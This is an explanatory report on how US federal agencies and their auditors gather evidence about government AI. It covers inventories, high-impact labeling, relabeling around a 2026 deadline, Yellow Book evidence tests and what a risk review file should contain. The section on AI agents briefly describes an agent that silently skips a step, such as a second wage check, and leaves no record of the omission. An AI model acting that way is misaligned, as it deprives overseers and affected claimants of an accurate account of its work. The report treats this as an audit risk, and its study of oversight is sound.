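# Evidence for AI Risk Reviews and Audits in Government Agencies and Their Contractors

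## Who asks for evidence about government AI, and what counts as evidence

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to check benefit claims, look for fraud, translate interviews and draft documents. In the United States, federal policy requires most agencies to list these uses, review the risks of the consequential ones and give the people affected a way to appeal. These agencies have to be able to say what AI they use, whether anyone reviewed the risk, who approved a given action and what happened in a particular case.

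The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a program called REACH VET, which applies predictive models to health records to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, treats the program as both promising and risky, partly because the models code race explicitly. A budget official might ask whether the department has listed the program. A civil rights lawyer might ask who checked how the models treat race, and whether they did so before launch. A hospital manager might ask who decided to call one veteran and not another. If a veteran whom the models never flagged dies, the family will want to know what information the models had about the veteran that week. The department's list of AI systems would answer the budget official's question but would not help the family.

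### Who asks

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch, asks nearly every agency for evidence about its AI every year. Its current rules are in a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21 for short. Agencies must send OMB an inventory of their use cases, the specific purposes for which they use AI. They must also be ready to report how they manage "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights, safety or other listed interests. OMB uses templates and standard instructions, so the answers are comparable but contain little about any single decision.

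Inside the agency, the questions come from the Chief AI Officer, whom each agency head must name. This officer maintains the inventory, tracks high-impact uses, sets up the independent review required before any risk is accepted, and can waive a requirement for a particular use in writing. OMB also tells the officer to promote AI adoption, which is awkward because the same person should hold up any deployment that lacks a risk review. A lot also depends on the individual office. Langevin writes that some Chief AI Officers are career officials with their own staff, while others are acting or hold the title alongside an unrelated portfolio.

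Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually ask for evidence later. An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, independent of its management, and GAO audits agencies for Congress. In June 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the department adopt a standard definition of AI and a central repository of AI projects, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Without such a repository or a similar list, auditors have no set of projects to sample from.

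GAO has since audited inventories and also used them as evidence. In one review of 23 agencies, GAO found that ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, including the inventory, while twelve had met only some and one was exempt. For another review, on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it, which excluded any agency that used it without reporting it. GAO interviewed officials and read the inventories of every selected agency except the Defense Department, which does not have to submit one.

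The National Archives asks whether an agency kept the records the law required it to keep. Its memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, covers prompts, outputs, data, audit trails and software. Graham (2026) reported the memorandum as new on August 28, 2026, in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*.

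Contracting officers, who sign and manage government contracts, need to question vendors early, because an agency may find it hard to get test results or logs later if the contract doesn't give it a right to them. OMB encourages agencies to document what a purchased system can and cannot do and where its training data came from. FedScoop reported that a GAO audit of 44 AI contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, found that the selected agencies were not systematically collecting lessons learned from these purchases.

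People affected by a decision ask about their own case. Under M-25-21, agencies must give them a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A person who loses a benefit therefore cannot sue an agency just for breaking M-25-21 and has to rely on other law, such as the benefits statute or the constitutional right to due process. If the case gets to court, the judge will want to know what information the agency had and why it decided as it did.

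### Evidence, documentation, logs, records and audits

Agencies tend to give all these people whatever they have, which may be a policy, a printout or a very large database. Whether that helps depends on distinctions that are easy to overlook.

Evidence is information that supports or undermines an answer to a particular question. A test report can be good evidence about a model's accuracy without being evidence about who approved its launch. Documentation is what people write to describe a system or a decision, such as a design description or an impact assessment. A log is data that a system writes automatically about events as they happen. A record, here meaning a federal record, is recorded information that US law requires an agency to keep until an approved schedule allows its disposal; only some logs qualify. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the activity, who gathers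 evidence and compares what the agency did with what it should have done. A risk review is the agency's own work, though an auditor may check whether it took place and was done well.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that look fraudulent, and requires a caseworker to review each flag before payment stops. After a claimant complains, the agency produces a log entry: 2:14:09 p.m., claim 5512, flag confirmed, user jlee. The entry is genuine, and the agency stored it properly. But the auditor wants to know whether a person reviewed the claim, and the entry shows only that something using the account jlee sent a confirmation. Lee may have read the file for ten minutes or clicked through forty flags without opening any of them, or a script may have been running under Lee's login. The entry also doesn't show what was on the screen or whether Lee had the authority to stop a payment.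 The neighboring entries might help a little. If the same account confirmed claim 5511 one second earlier, that would suggest no one reviewed claim 5512 before confirming the flag.

### The test that auditors apply

US government auditors have a formal test for cases like this one. It comes from the Government Auditing Standards, which GAO publishes and everyone calls the Yellow Book. GAO's own auditors use them, as do inspectors general, state and local auditors, and auditors of entities that receive government awards, as GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024) explains, so the standards can matter to contractors as well. The 2024 edition governs performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025, according to GAO's *Yellow Book* page. (A performance audit examines how well a program works or whether it follows the rules, where a financial audit examines the accounts.)

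The core of GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the standards on evidence, is a duty to obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for whatever the auditors conclude. Sufficiency is about quantity: there has to be enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. The greater the risk of a wrong conclusion, the more evidence the auditors need, and the stronger the evidence, the less of it will do. Appropriateness is about quality, and GAO breaks it into three parts:

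- Relevance: the evidence has a logical relationship to the issue, and some importance for it.
- Validity: the evidence represents what it purports to represent.
- Reliability: the results are consistent when someone measures or tests the information, and other evidence can support them.

Having more entries does not make up for a failure on any of these, because a million entries like the one for claim 5512 would still record only clicks.

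Validity is probably the hardest of the three for AI. GAO describes a health care case from research by Obermeyer and colleagues. A model scored patients to find those who would benefit from extra care, and it did not use race as an input. But the developers had used health spending as a stand-in for health need, and Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs. Among patients with equal scores, the Black patients were therefore at higher risk of bad outcomes. A list of the model's variables would have been valid evidence that it did not use race, but not that it treated patients alike.

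The standards also give auditors rules of thumb for judging sources. Evidence that auditors observe or compute themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. Original documents are more reliable than copies, and a knowledgeable third party without a stake is more reliable than the managers of the program under audit. Applied to AI, this favors a test that auditors run themselves on the agency's data over an accuracy figure from the vendor's brochure. When evidence comes from a computer, auditors have to consider whether the data are complete and accurate enough for the purpose, and how well the agency controls the system that produced them. The entry for claim 5512 is weaker evidence if an administrator could have edited it without leaving a trace, even if nobody did.

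GAO sorts evidence by form into physical, documentary and testimonial. Logs are documentary, and testimony can help interpret them, so the auditor would naturally ask Lee. Lee's answer has some value, but Lee has an obvious interest in saying yes, so that answer and an ambiguous log may still not be enough evidence.

Auditors are not allowed to use evidence that fails the test to support a finding. They can look for corroboration elsewhere or narrow the audit, and they can also report the gap itself as a finding. A full finding has four elements. In the example, the criterion is the rule that a caseworker reviews each flag, and the condition is that payments stopped with nothing to show that a review took place. The cause is software that records the confirmation but not whether anyone opened the file, and the effect is that people lost money on decisions the agency cannot justify. The agency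 could receive this finding even if every caseworker had done the job conscientiously.

### GAO's framework for AI

The Yellow Book applies to any government program. In June 2021, GAO published a framework specifically for AI. GAO tried to work out what evidence auditors should collect when a system is partly opaque, either because the software is inherently hard to understand or because the vendor keeps its workings secret. GAO based the framework on a two-day expert forum in September 2020, interviews, and a literature review. It included a practice only if at least two independent sources described it as important.

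The result is 31 practices under four principles. Governance (nine practices) covers goals, roles, risk management and compliance. Data (eight) covers where the data came from, how reliable they are and whether they represent the people concerned. Performance (nine) covers metrics, testing, bias and human supervision. Monitoring (five) covers what happens after launch, including "drift", a change in the incoming data or in their relationship to the model's predictions.

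Each practice comes with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor, which generally involve collecting documents, reviewing them, and then interviewing people. For human supervision, GAO suggests asking how far the agency has followed its own procedures, which is a more specific question than whether it has any. Auditors should collect those procedures, along with assessments of how the workload is divided between people and the AI system. In Lee's case, those assessments might show whether one caseworker had time to review the flags. For traceability, the auditor collects monitoring results and change logs covering corrective actions and versions of the system. Without a change log, an auditor who arrives in November may test a different model from the one that flagged the claim in March.

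GAO cannot force agencies to adopt the framework, but the framework shows them how auditors are likely to evaluate their systems. A forum participant said some organizations think it safer not to collect data on race or sex because the data might expose them to discrimination claims. Another thought auditors could conclude that an organization is not testing for gender discrimination if it professes concern about the problem but deliberately records nothing about gender. Both observations seem right, and an agency's lawyers may well advise against collecting such data while its auditors advise collecting it.

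### The legal basis

The authority for these demands comes from presidential orders, two statutes and a series of OMB memoranda. According to GAO's summary, Executive Order 13960 of December 3, 2020, set nine principles for federal AI, including that its use be traceable, regularly monitored and accountable, and directed OMB to write common policy. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and is the basis for the compliance plans that agencies must publish every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made the inventory of use cases a statutory requirement.

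In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to GAO. On March 28, 2024, OMB set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI in a memorandum called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, and on April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum kept much of the old one, including the Chief AI Officers, the annual inventory, the impact assessment and the waivers. OMB merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and now requires whoever accepts the risk to sign for it. It dropped the duties to give public notice in plain language and to let people opt out, as Langevin sets out. It also dropped a suggestion that inspectors general sit on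 agencies' AI boards. A statute requires the inventory, but the detailed rules on risk review rest on a memorandum, and the previous memorandum lasted about a year.

### Why AI agents leave more to account for

M-25-21 applies to both simple statistical models and fully autonomous systems, and some of these are much easier to explain afterwards than others. A scoring model, like the one that flagged claim 5512, takes a fixed set of facts and returns a number. To account for one score, an agency needs the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold for a flag and the caseworker's next action, which all fit in one row of a table.

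A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions or draft letters. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) defines AI agents as systems that "not only create content but also operate autonomously" to accomplish complex tasks. A common design runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a database search, and ordinary software carries it out and passes the result back. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

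An agent handling the fraud work might open the claim, look up the claimant's wages, read two letters, notice a mismatch, draft a notice and put a hold on the payment. At six steps per claim, a thousand claims produce six thousand log entries, which are of little use unless something links the entries for each claim. Each step also relied on a permission that somebody granted and on data that may have changed since. If the agent misread one of the letters, the hold follows logically from that mistake, and a log of the hold alone doesn't reveal it. Lee may have approved the investigation without approving the hold. OMB counts it as a risk when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", and an agent that never checked a second wage database probably left no record of the omission.

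Officials wrote most of the current guidance with simpler tools than agents in mind. The National Archives lists five common uses of AI in agencies, and in each one a person prompts the system for an answer, a summary, a draft, a transcript or a revision. The Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. GAO designed its 2021 framework around machine learning models that predict outcomes from data. OMB's M-25-21 has no separate rules for agents, and its definition of traceability concerns an agency's ability to track and audit its datasets. An agency could meet that definition and still be unable to explain why the agent put a hold on claim 5512.

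## The AI inventory and the high-impact label

People can't ask why an agent put a hold on claim 5512 unless they know that the agency uses AI on claims. Outsiders usually learn this from the annual AI inventory. Each agency compiles its own, and OMB combines them into one public file. The agencies decide for themselves what to list and which entries to label high-impact. The label matters more than the listing because the minimum practices in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI.

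### What an entry records

Agencies inventory AI by use case, so each purpose gets its own entry. A benefits agency that uses one language model to translate interviews and to draft denial letters should make two entries. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also lets one use case cover several models and datasets, according to an audit that GAO published in March 2026. The number of use cases is therefore a poor measure of how much AI an agency has. It also doesn't reflect scale, since a tool for ten analysts counts the same as one that screens a million tax returns.

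It isn't always clear what counts as AI. OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but it doesn't exclude any system for being too simple. A rule that flags every claim with a wage mismatch above $500 is not AI, but a three-variable statistical model that learned from past cases to flag the same claims is. IRS officials told GAO that the government-wide instructions covered all regression models (a standard statistical tool for prediction) in 2023 but not in 2024. That change alone may explain why some entries appeared in the inventory and later disappeared.

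Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies list an AI use at any of four stages. A use is in pre-deployment while the agency develops or buys it, in pilot during a limited test, and deployed once it supports the agency's work. A retired use stays on the list for one more year. The agency can then drop it but may not reuse its identification number. OMB issues instructions for each year's inventory, so these details can change.

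For each use, the agency gives a name, the responsible bureau, the stage, and whether the use is high-impact. It describes the problem, the expected benefits and the system's outputs in its own words. It also reports who built the system, what data was used to train or test it, whether it involves personal information, and whether it has an authorization to operate, the standard security approval for federal computer systems. Another field lists the demographic variables that a model explicitly uses. A civil rights lawyer interested in REACH VET could learn from that field that the models use race, but would have to ask the department how.

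An agency must complete nine more fields for a deployed high-impact use. It reports whether it tested the system before launch, completed an impact assessment and had an independent review. It answers similar questions about monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. It also describes the potential impacts and how it consulted users and the public. Seven of the nine fields are multiple-choice questions, so an agency can report that it completed an impact assessment without showing it to anyone.

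Agencies don't need to fill in these nine fields for pilots or uses still in development, however risky those might become. Veterans Affairs had 215 high-impact uses in the consolidated 2025 data. When it updated its inventory around April 2026, it filled in the fields for the 90 it had deployed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

### What agencies may leave out

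OMB considers it impracticable to list every office's use of commercial software, so it names 20 common uses that agencies may certify in bulk, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, writing first drafts, generating code and unlocking phones by face recognition. Any high-impact use still needs its own entry, even if it relies on a product that all staff have. The benefits agency could certify in bulk that its staff draft memos with an AI assistant. If they also use the assistant to write the reasons for denying a claim, the agency should consider whether that use is high-impact. An auditor who sees only "first drafts" on the bulk list can't tell whether the agency considered this for the denial letters.

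The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory. OMB exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices too, but it exempts the Defense Department only from the inventory. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, which are computer systems used for intelligence, weapons, military command and similar purposes. High-impact AI in a military personnel office may therefore need a risk review even though it appears on no public inventory.

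Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and AI for basic or applied research. But research belongs in the inventory if its purpose is to develop an application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving the AI into its operations.

An agency can also report a use to OMB but keep it off the public list, for instance if a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. OMB doesn't accept embarrassment or a wish to conceal lawbreaking as a reason, and agencies must publish whatever details they can. Even so, the public list can be much shorter than the internal one. GAO reports that the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory in 2024 and published 49. By June 2025, the internal inventory had 126 uses, 65 of which the IRS marked as sensitive or as research it did not have to report.

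### When AI is high-impact

AI meets the high-impact definition when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on a listed interest. These interests include civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and sensitive government information. Agencies mostly argue about whether the output is a principal basis for the decision or action.

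OMB writes "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. This is easy to misread as "the" principal basis, which is much harder to meet. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, words the test that way. The previous administration used a broader test, which asked whether AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. OMB notes that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being a principal basis for the result, and that it can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

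OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring, and the detection of fraud against government services. The model that flagged claim 5512 falls under fraud detection. If an agency determines that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact, an official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the determination and must give it to OMB on request. Agencies must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification. The 2025 reporting guidance gives a procedure for publishing waivers but none for publishing determinations.

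The presumption is weaker than it looks because OMB applies it to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's action in one of the categories, and agencies rebut it by arguing that the AI is not a principal basis. The consolidated 2025 data contain 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four uses with the label. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies gave the principal basis test as their reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover a search tool that finds the right page of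 a file, and a full risk review of that tool would be hard to justify.

### A model that only ranks files

An agency might have 5,000 suspicious claims and enough investigators to examine 200 of them a month. A model ranks the claims, and the investigators read the top 200 from scratch. If an investigator then stops a payment, the agency can fairly argue that it based that decision on the file, not the rank. But it chose which 200 people to investigate by rank alone.

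So the answer depends on what an investigation does to a claimant. The effect is plainly significant if the agency holds payments while it investigates, but probably not if an investigator reads the file and most claimants never hear about it. The same model would almost certainly be high-impact if it ranked applications for emergency housing, because families at the bottom would wait without any official having decided that they should.

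Agencies have taken the narrow view in cases like these. Brookings found that nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department lost their risk label between 2024 and 2025. Its examples of uses that lost the label include machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. An agent may well look at each threat eventually, but one that the model wrongly ranks low could wait too long.

FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a disagreement at the Small Business Administration (SBA) over whether a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. Managers told the inspector general that it was not, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general believed that it was, which seems the better reading if a flag starts an investigation. Fraud detection is one of the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, so the managers'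 reasoning should at least be in writing. According to the inspector general, the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

### Résumé screening

On August 27, 2026, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that many common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, even though OMB's presumption covers pre-employment screening (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). OPM thought agencies were being too cautious about using AI to speed up hiring, which takes the government 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*.

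Kupor's argument is about where the justification for a decision comes from. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, then the official's review justifies the decision and the AI's output does not. A signature alone doesn't achieve this. Kupor tells agencies to look at what in fact justifies the decision, so AI can be a principal basis even when a person formally approves every result. The memo applies this to particular tasks:

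| Task for the AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a job announcement | The official reviews and revises the draft before adopting it | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
| Screen résumés for minimum qualifications | The official reviews the whole application and justifies the result from it | Officials in practice ratify the AI's output without reviewing the documents |
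| Recommend whom to reject or refer | The official records an independent conclusion based on the application | The official's reasons only restate the AI's |
| Score or rank candidates | The official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers | The official cannot trace the score or check how the AI reached it |

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the AI summarizes each application and marks 250 people as unqualified. To avoid the high-impact label, an official has to review all 400 applications in full. At ten minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, which uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. An official in a hurry may read the 150 applications the AI did not mark as unqualified and skim the rest. The AI is then a principal basis for rejecting 250 people, whatever the agency wrote in its determination. Kupor also asks agencies to check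 the AI's accuracy by sampling its results, especially those that would remove an applicant. That is sensible, but it suggests that OPM expects officials to rely on the summaries more than the rest of the test allows.

Another difficulty is that an agency usually chooses the label before launch, based on a description of how officials will work, and the label is correct only if they go on to work that way. Kupor offers template wording in which agencies promise to revisit that determination if audits show that the review isn't functioning as documented. To keep that promise, an agency needs some record of what its officials opened and read.

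In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but pointed out that an AI system that assesses candidates and makes recommendations will strongly influence who gets the job, and can still escape the minimum practices. The objection holds even for a conscientious official, because anyone who reads the AI's summary first will find it hard to judge the application independently.

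An auditor could accept that an agency followed OPM's memo and still conclude that it chose the wrong label. Kupor consulted OMB but presents the assessments as OPM's views, leaves each determination to the agency, and says that M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with the memo.

### The 2025 totals

The consolidated 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 percent increase from 1,757 the year before. But OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* has 2,133 use cases as of January 23, 2025, which makes the increase about 69 percent. The 1,757 figure probably comes from an earlier version of the 2024 data. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* links to a version current as of December 16, 2024, the day submissions were due, and OMB kept adding late submissions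 after that.

Reports also differ on the number of agencies. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The larger number may include agencies that sent only a bulk list or a notice that they use no AI, though neither source explains the difference. 41 seems the safer figure for agencies with at least one individual entry.

Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, mainly by including research and development, but had made no major change in what it used. With NASA excluded from both years, the total rose about 51 percent, from 2,115 to 3,186.

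Agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 uses (12.3 percent) high-impact. In 2024 they had put 351 uses (16.5 percent) in the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, including tools that summarize clinical data and a voice bot for its call center. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so it will have a lot of high-impact AI, but the Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, and labeled very few of them high-impact. Part of the difference must come from how readily each department applies the label, so the counts are a poor guide to where the risk is.

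### What audits of the inventories found

In December 2023, GAO reported on the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. GAO compared the entries with the federal instructions and found that only five agencies gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage, and two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. This method is good at finding blanks and mistakes in the entries, but it is unlikely to find uses that agencies left out.

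GAO went further at the IRS, where it checked that required fields were complete and dates consistent, and also reviewed documents and interviewed officials to look for missing uses. Over a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the use would benefit the agency. GAO also found that several AI tools were missing from even the internal inventory. IRS officials said they had these tools under contract to help build criminal cases. Other uses were listed late. For example, the IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats among its computer users, but didn't list it until June 2025. Officials blamed changing requirements and the time it took to communicate them within the agency.

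The SBA published no inventory until March 12, 2026. For GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published that May, auditors compared the agency's actions with the law and OMB's guidance, read an internal list, and interviewed officials. The SBA had adopted a machine learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but the officials said that from 2021 through 2023 they had believed there was nothing to report. They had missed the system because they asked only the office of the Chief Information Officer about AI. In 2024 the agency had an internal list of 21 uses but didn't publish it. Nobody could tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and key decisions hadn't been documented.

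The March 2026 inventory listed seven uses. That September, the SBA's inspector general found that the inventory omitted the disputed fraud pilot, FedScoop reported. Pilots belong in the inventory, so the system's trial status would not excuse the omission. The SBA agreed to set up a process for collecting uses from across the agency.

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general reviewed the department's AI inventory for fiscal year 2024. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the department relied on offices to report their own AI once a year, and that the inspector general warned this could create "a false sense of security" and contribute to shadow AI (AI that staff use without approval). USDA OIG (2026) recommended that the department develop a process to review its inventory continually.

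The FBI's figures are harder to interpret. Its Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The public inventory from January listed 50. An FBI spokesperson said that additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. Because the FBI's AI use was growing fast, those could account for much of the gap. The FBI may also have lawfully withheld sensitive uses. But agencies must list uses that are still in development, so any of the other 89 that were under way in December and not exempt should have appeared. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* noted that the Justice Department, the FBI's parent agency, called its own 2025 inventory incomplete. Without start dates for the 89, outsiders cannot tell how many the FBI should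 have listed.

### Relabeling around the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. An agency could also avoid the requirement by deciding that a use wasn't high-impact after all. FedScoop compared inventories from before and after the deadline and found several such changes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the label from an AI records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio. Veterans Affairs kept the label on four deployed uses but moved them back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them either.

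The innocent explanation is that agencies were too cautious at first and looked more closely when the deadline forced them to. This fits Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office work, much of which is on OMB's bulk list. The less innocent explanation is that agencies removed labels because doing so takes less work than carrying out a risk review. The timing supports this, as does the test's heavy reliance on the agency's own description of how people use the output. The EPA told FedScoop that it was confirming the status of its uses as part of routine verification, while Energy did not respond. The EPA also kept the label on its one deployed high-impact use, even though that use had not yet met all the requirements and an agency intent on evasion would have had more reason to relabel it than the others.

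Copilot Studio is a tool for building AI assistants and agents. Someone at the laboratory could use it to build one agent that answers questions about parking and another that screens job applicants. Neither label fits the whole tool, so the laboratory would need to assess each agent by its purpose.

Brookings looked for the same thing over a longer period. It matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, because some agencies don't give their uses consistent identification numbers. Of the matched uses with a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. More than half of the downgrades were based on the principal basis test. Some downgrades were to be expected, because OMB changed the definition between the two inventories. The method also misses any use that an agency renamed.

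The written determination is the best evidence for telling the two explanations apart. If an official signed it on March 30 and it describes the same workflow as February's entry, an auditor should ask what changed the official's mind. A determination that describes a new step, in which staff check the source documents, is more convincing if staff actually take that step. For the four uses at Veterans Affairs, usage logs would help show whether clinicians stopped using the systems, as OMB requires, or the department changed only the paperwork. Determinations may be missing for uses outside the 15 categories, since OMB requires written notice only for uses inside them. OMB also expects the Chief AI Officer to track determinations centrally, so an auditor can reasonably ask for that list.

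### Using an entry as evidence

An inventory entry is good evidence of which AI use the agency declared, how it described that use and which label it chose. This can matter in a dispute. If the agency had listed the fraud model as deployed and high-impact, it could not credibly tell the claimant in claim 5512 that it didn't use AI on claims, or that nobody had thought the model consequential.

An inventory entry is weaker evidence for anything the agency would have had to check. The SBA's inventory gave 2025 operational dates for its seven uses, but officials told GAO that all seven were still in early development and had no end users. The Department of Energy listed a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory as not high-impact but reported that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review, according to FedScoop. A use that isn't high-impact needs no waiver, so either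 the label is wrong or the waiver was unnecessary. If a use is missing from an inventory, the agency may have forgotten it, withheld it, certified it in bulk or had no duty to report it.

The date of the entry matters too. The EPA released its 2025 inventory on February 10, 2026, and EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) now offers one file dated April 7 and another dated May 4. An auditor who wants to know what an agency had declared when it stopped a payment in March needs the version posted at that time, and should save a copy before the agency replaces it.

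## What a risk review file must contain

For the fraud model that flagged claim 5512, the benefits agency's inventory entry would state whether the agency completed an impact assessment. An auditor needs the assessment itself to check a "yes", and the test results, training records and other documents to check the nearby answers. OMB requires agencies to document how they implement the seven minimum practices for each high-impact use, but prescribes no format. An agency may therefore keep these records in one folder or across several offices, though an auditor will notice if the agency is slow to find them.

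### The seven minimum practices

Apart from the impact assessment, M-25-21 names few of the documents that would prove an agency did what it had to do. For the fraud model, the proof might look like this:

| Practice | What the agency must do | What would show that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test for the outcomes it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks | Dated test plan and results, the test data, the model version, the mitigation plan |
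| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it | The signed assessment and its earlier versions |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm, worse performance, and changes in the system or its setting | Later results beside the launch results, and what staff did about any decline |
| Operator training | Train and assess the people who act on the output, for that particular system | Course material, and each operator's dates and results |
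| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable | The written procedure, records of interventions, a test of the fail-safe |
| Remedies or appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | Notices to claimants, and appeal files with dates and outcomes |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | The comments, and the changes that followed |

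Every practice except pre-deployment testing continues after launch, so a file can be complete on the first day and inadequate a year later. Dates can also turn a document against the agency. If Lee began confirming flags in January and took the training in June, the training record proves that Lee worked untrained for five months. (Whether a trained caseworker's review amounts to anything is a separate question.)

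OMB qualifies several of the practices with phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate". Some of these qualifications are unavoidable, since a safety mechanism that has to act instantly can't wait for a person's approval, though the agency must still decide what oversight suits it. An agency that relies on one of these phrases should write down why. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a screening tool called Answer Engine, which the Transportation Security Administration began using on June 11, 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) labeled it high-impact but reported that an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling. DHS already runs a redress program for travelers, and OMB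 lets agencies adapt an existing process to cover AI. DHS should have named that program if it was relying on it.

### The seven parts of an impact assessment

OMB requires every impact assessment to cover at least these seven parts:

1. **Purpose and expected benefit.** The agency explains what the AI is for and how it should improve on the existing process, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis. "Better fraud detection" is hard to check later. "A third more fraudulent claims found by the same number of investigators" could turn out to be false, which makes it useful.
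2. **Data and model capability.** The agency summarizes the data behind the AI's design, development, training, testing and operation. It describes how it collected and prepared the data, why they suit the purpose, and whether it will publish them as open data. Where applicable, it also describes what they contain about groups that federal discrimination law protects.
3. **Potential impacts.** The agency documents possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and considers the effects of not using the AI as well. It refers to any relevant privacy impact assessment or waiver and describes how it plans to reduce harm, such as unlawful discrimination.
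4. **Reassessment.** The agency sets a schedule for reviewing the assessment and a procedure for doing so after a significant modification.
5. **Costs.** The agency summarizes direct costs and any expected savings.
6. **Independent review.** Someone in the agency who had no part in the development looks for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the person accepting the risk, in time for that person's decision.
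7. **Risk acceptance.** The person accepting the risk signs.

Watchdogs have found weak documentation of data, which belongs in part 2. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found the IRS inconsistent in tracking its data quality checks for high-impact models. The IRS may have run checks that it can't prove it ran. In 2024 GAO recommended that DHS document its data sources and make sure the data were reliable, and DHS agreed. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

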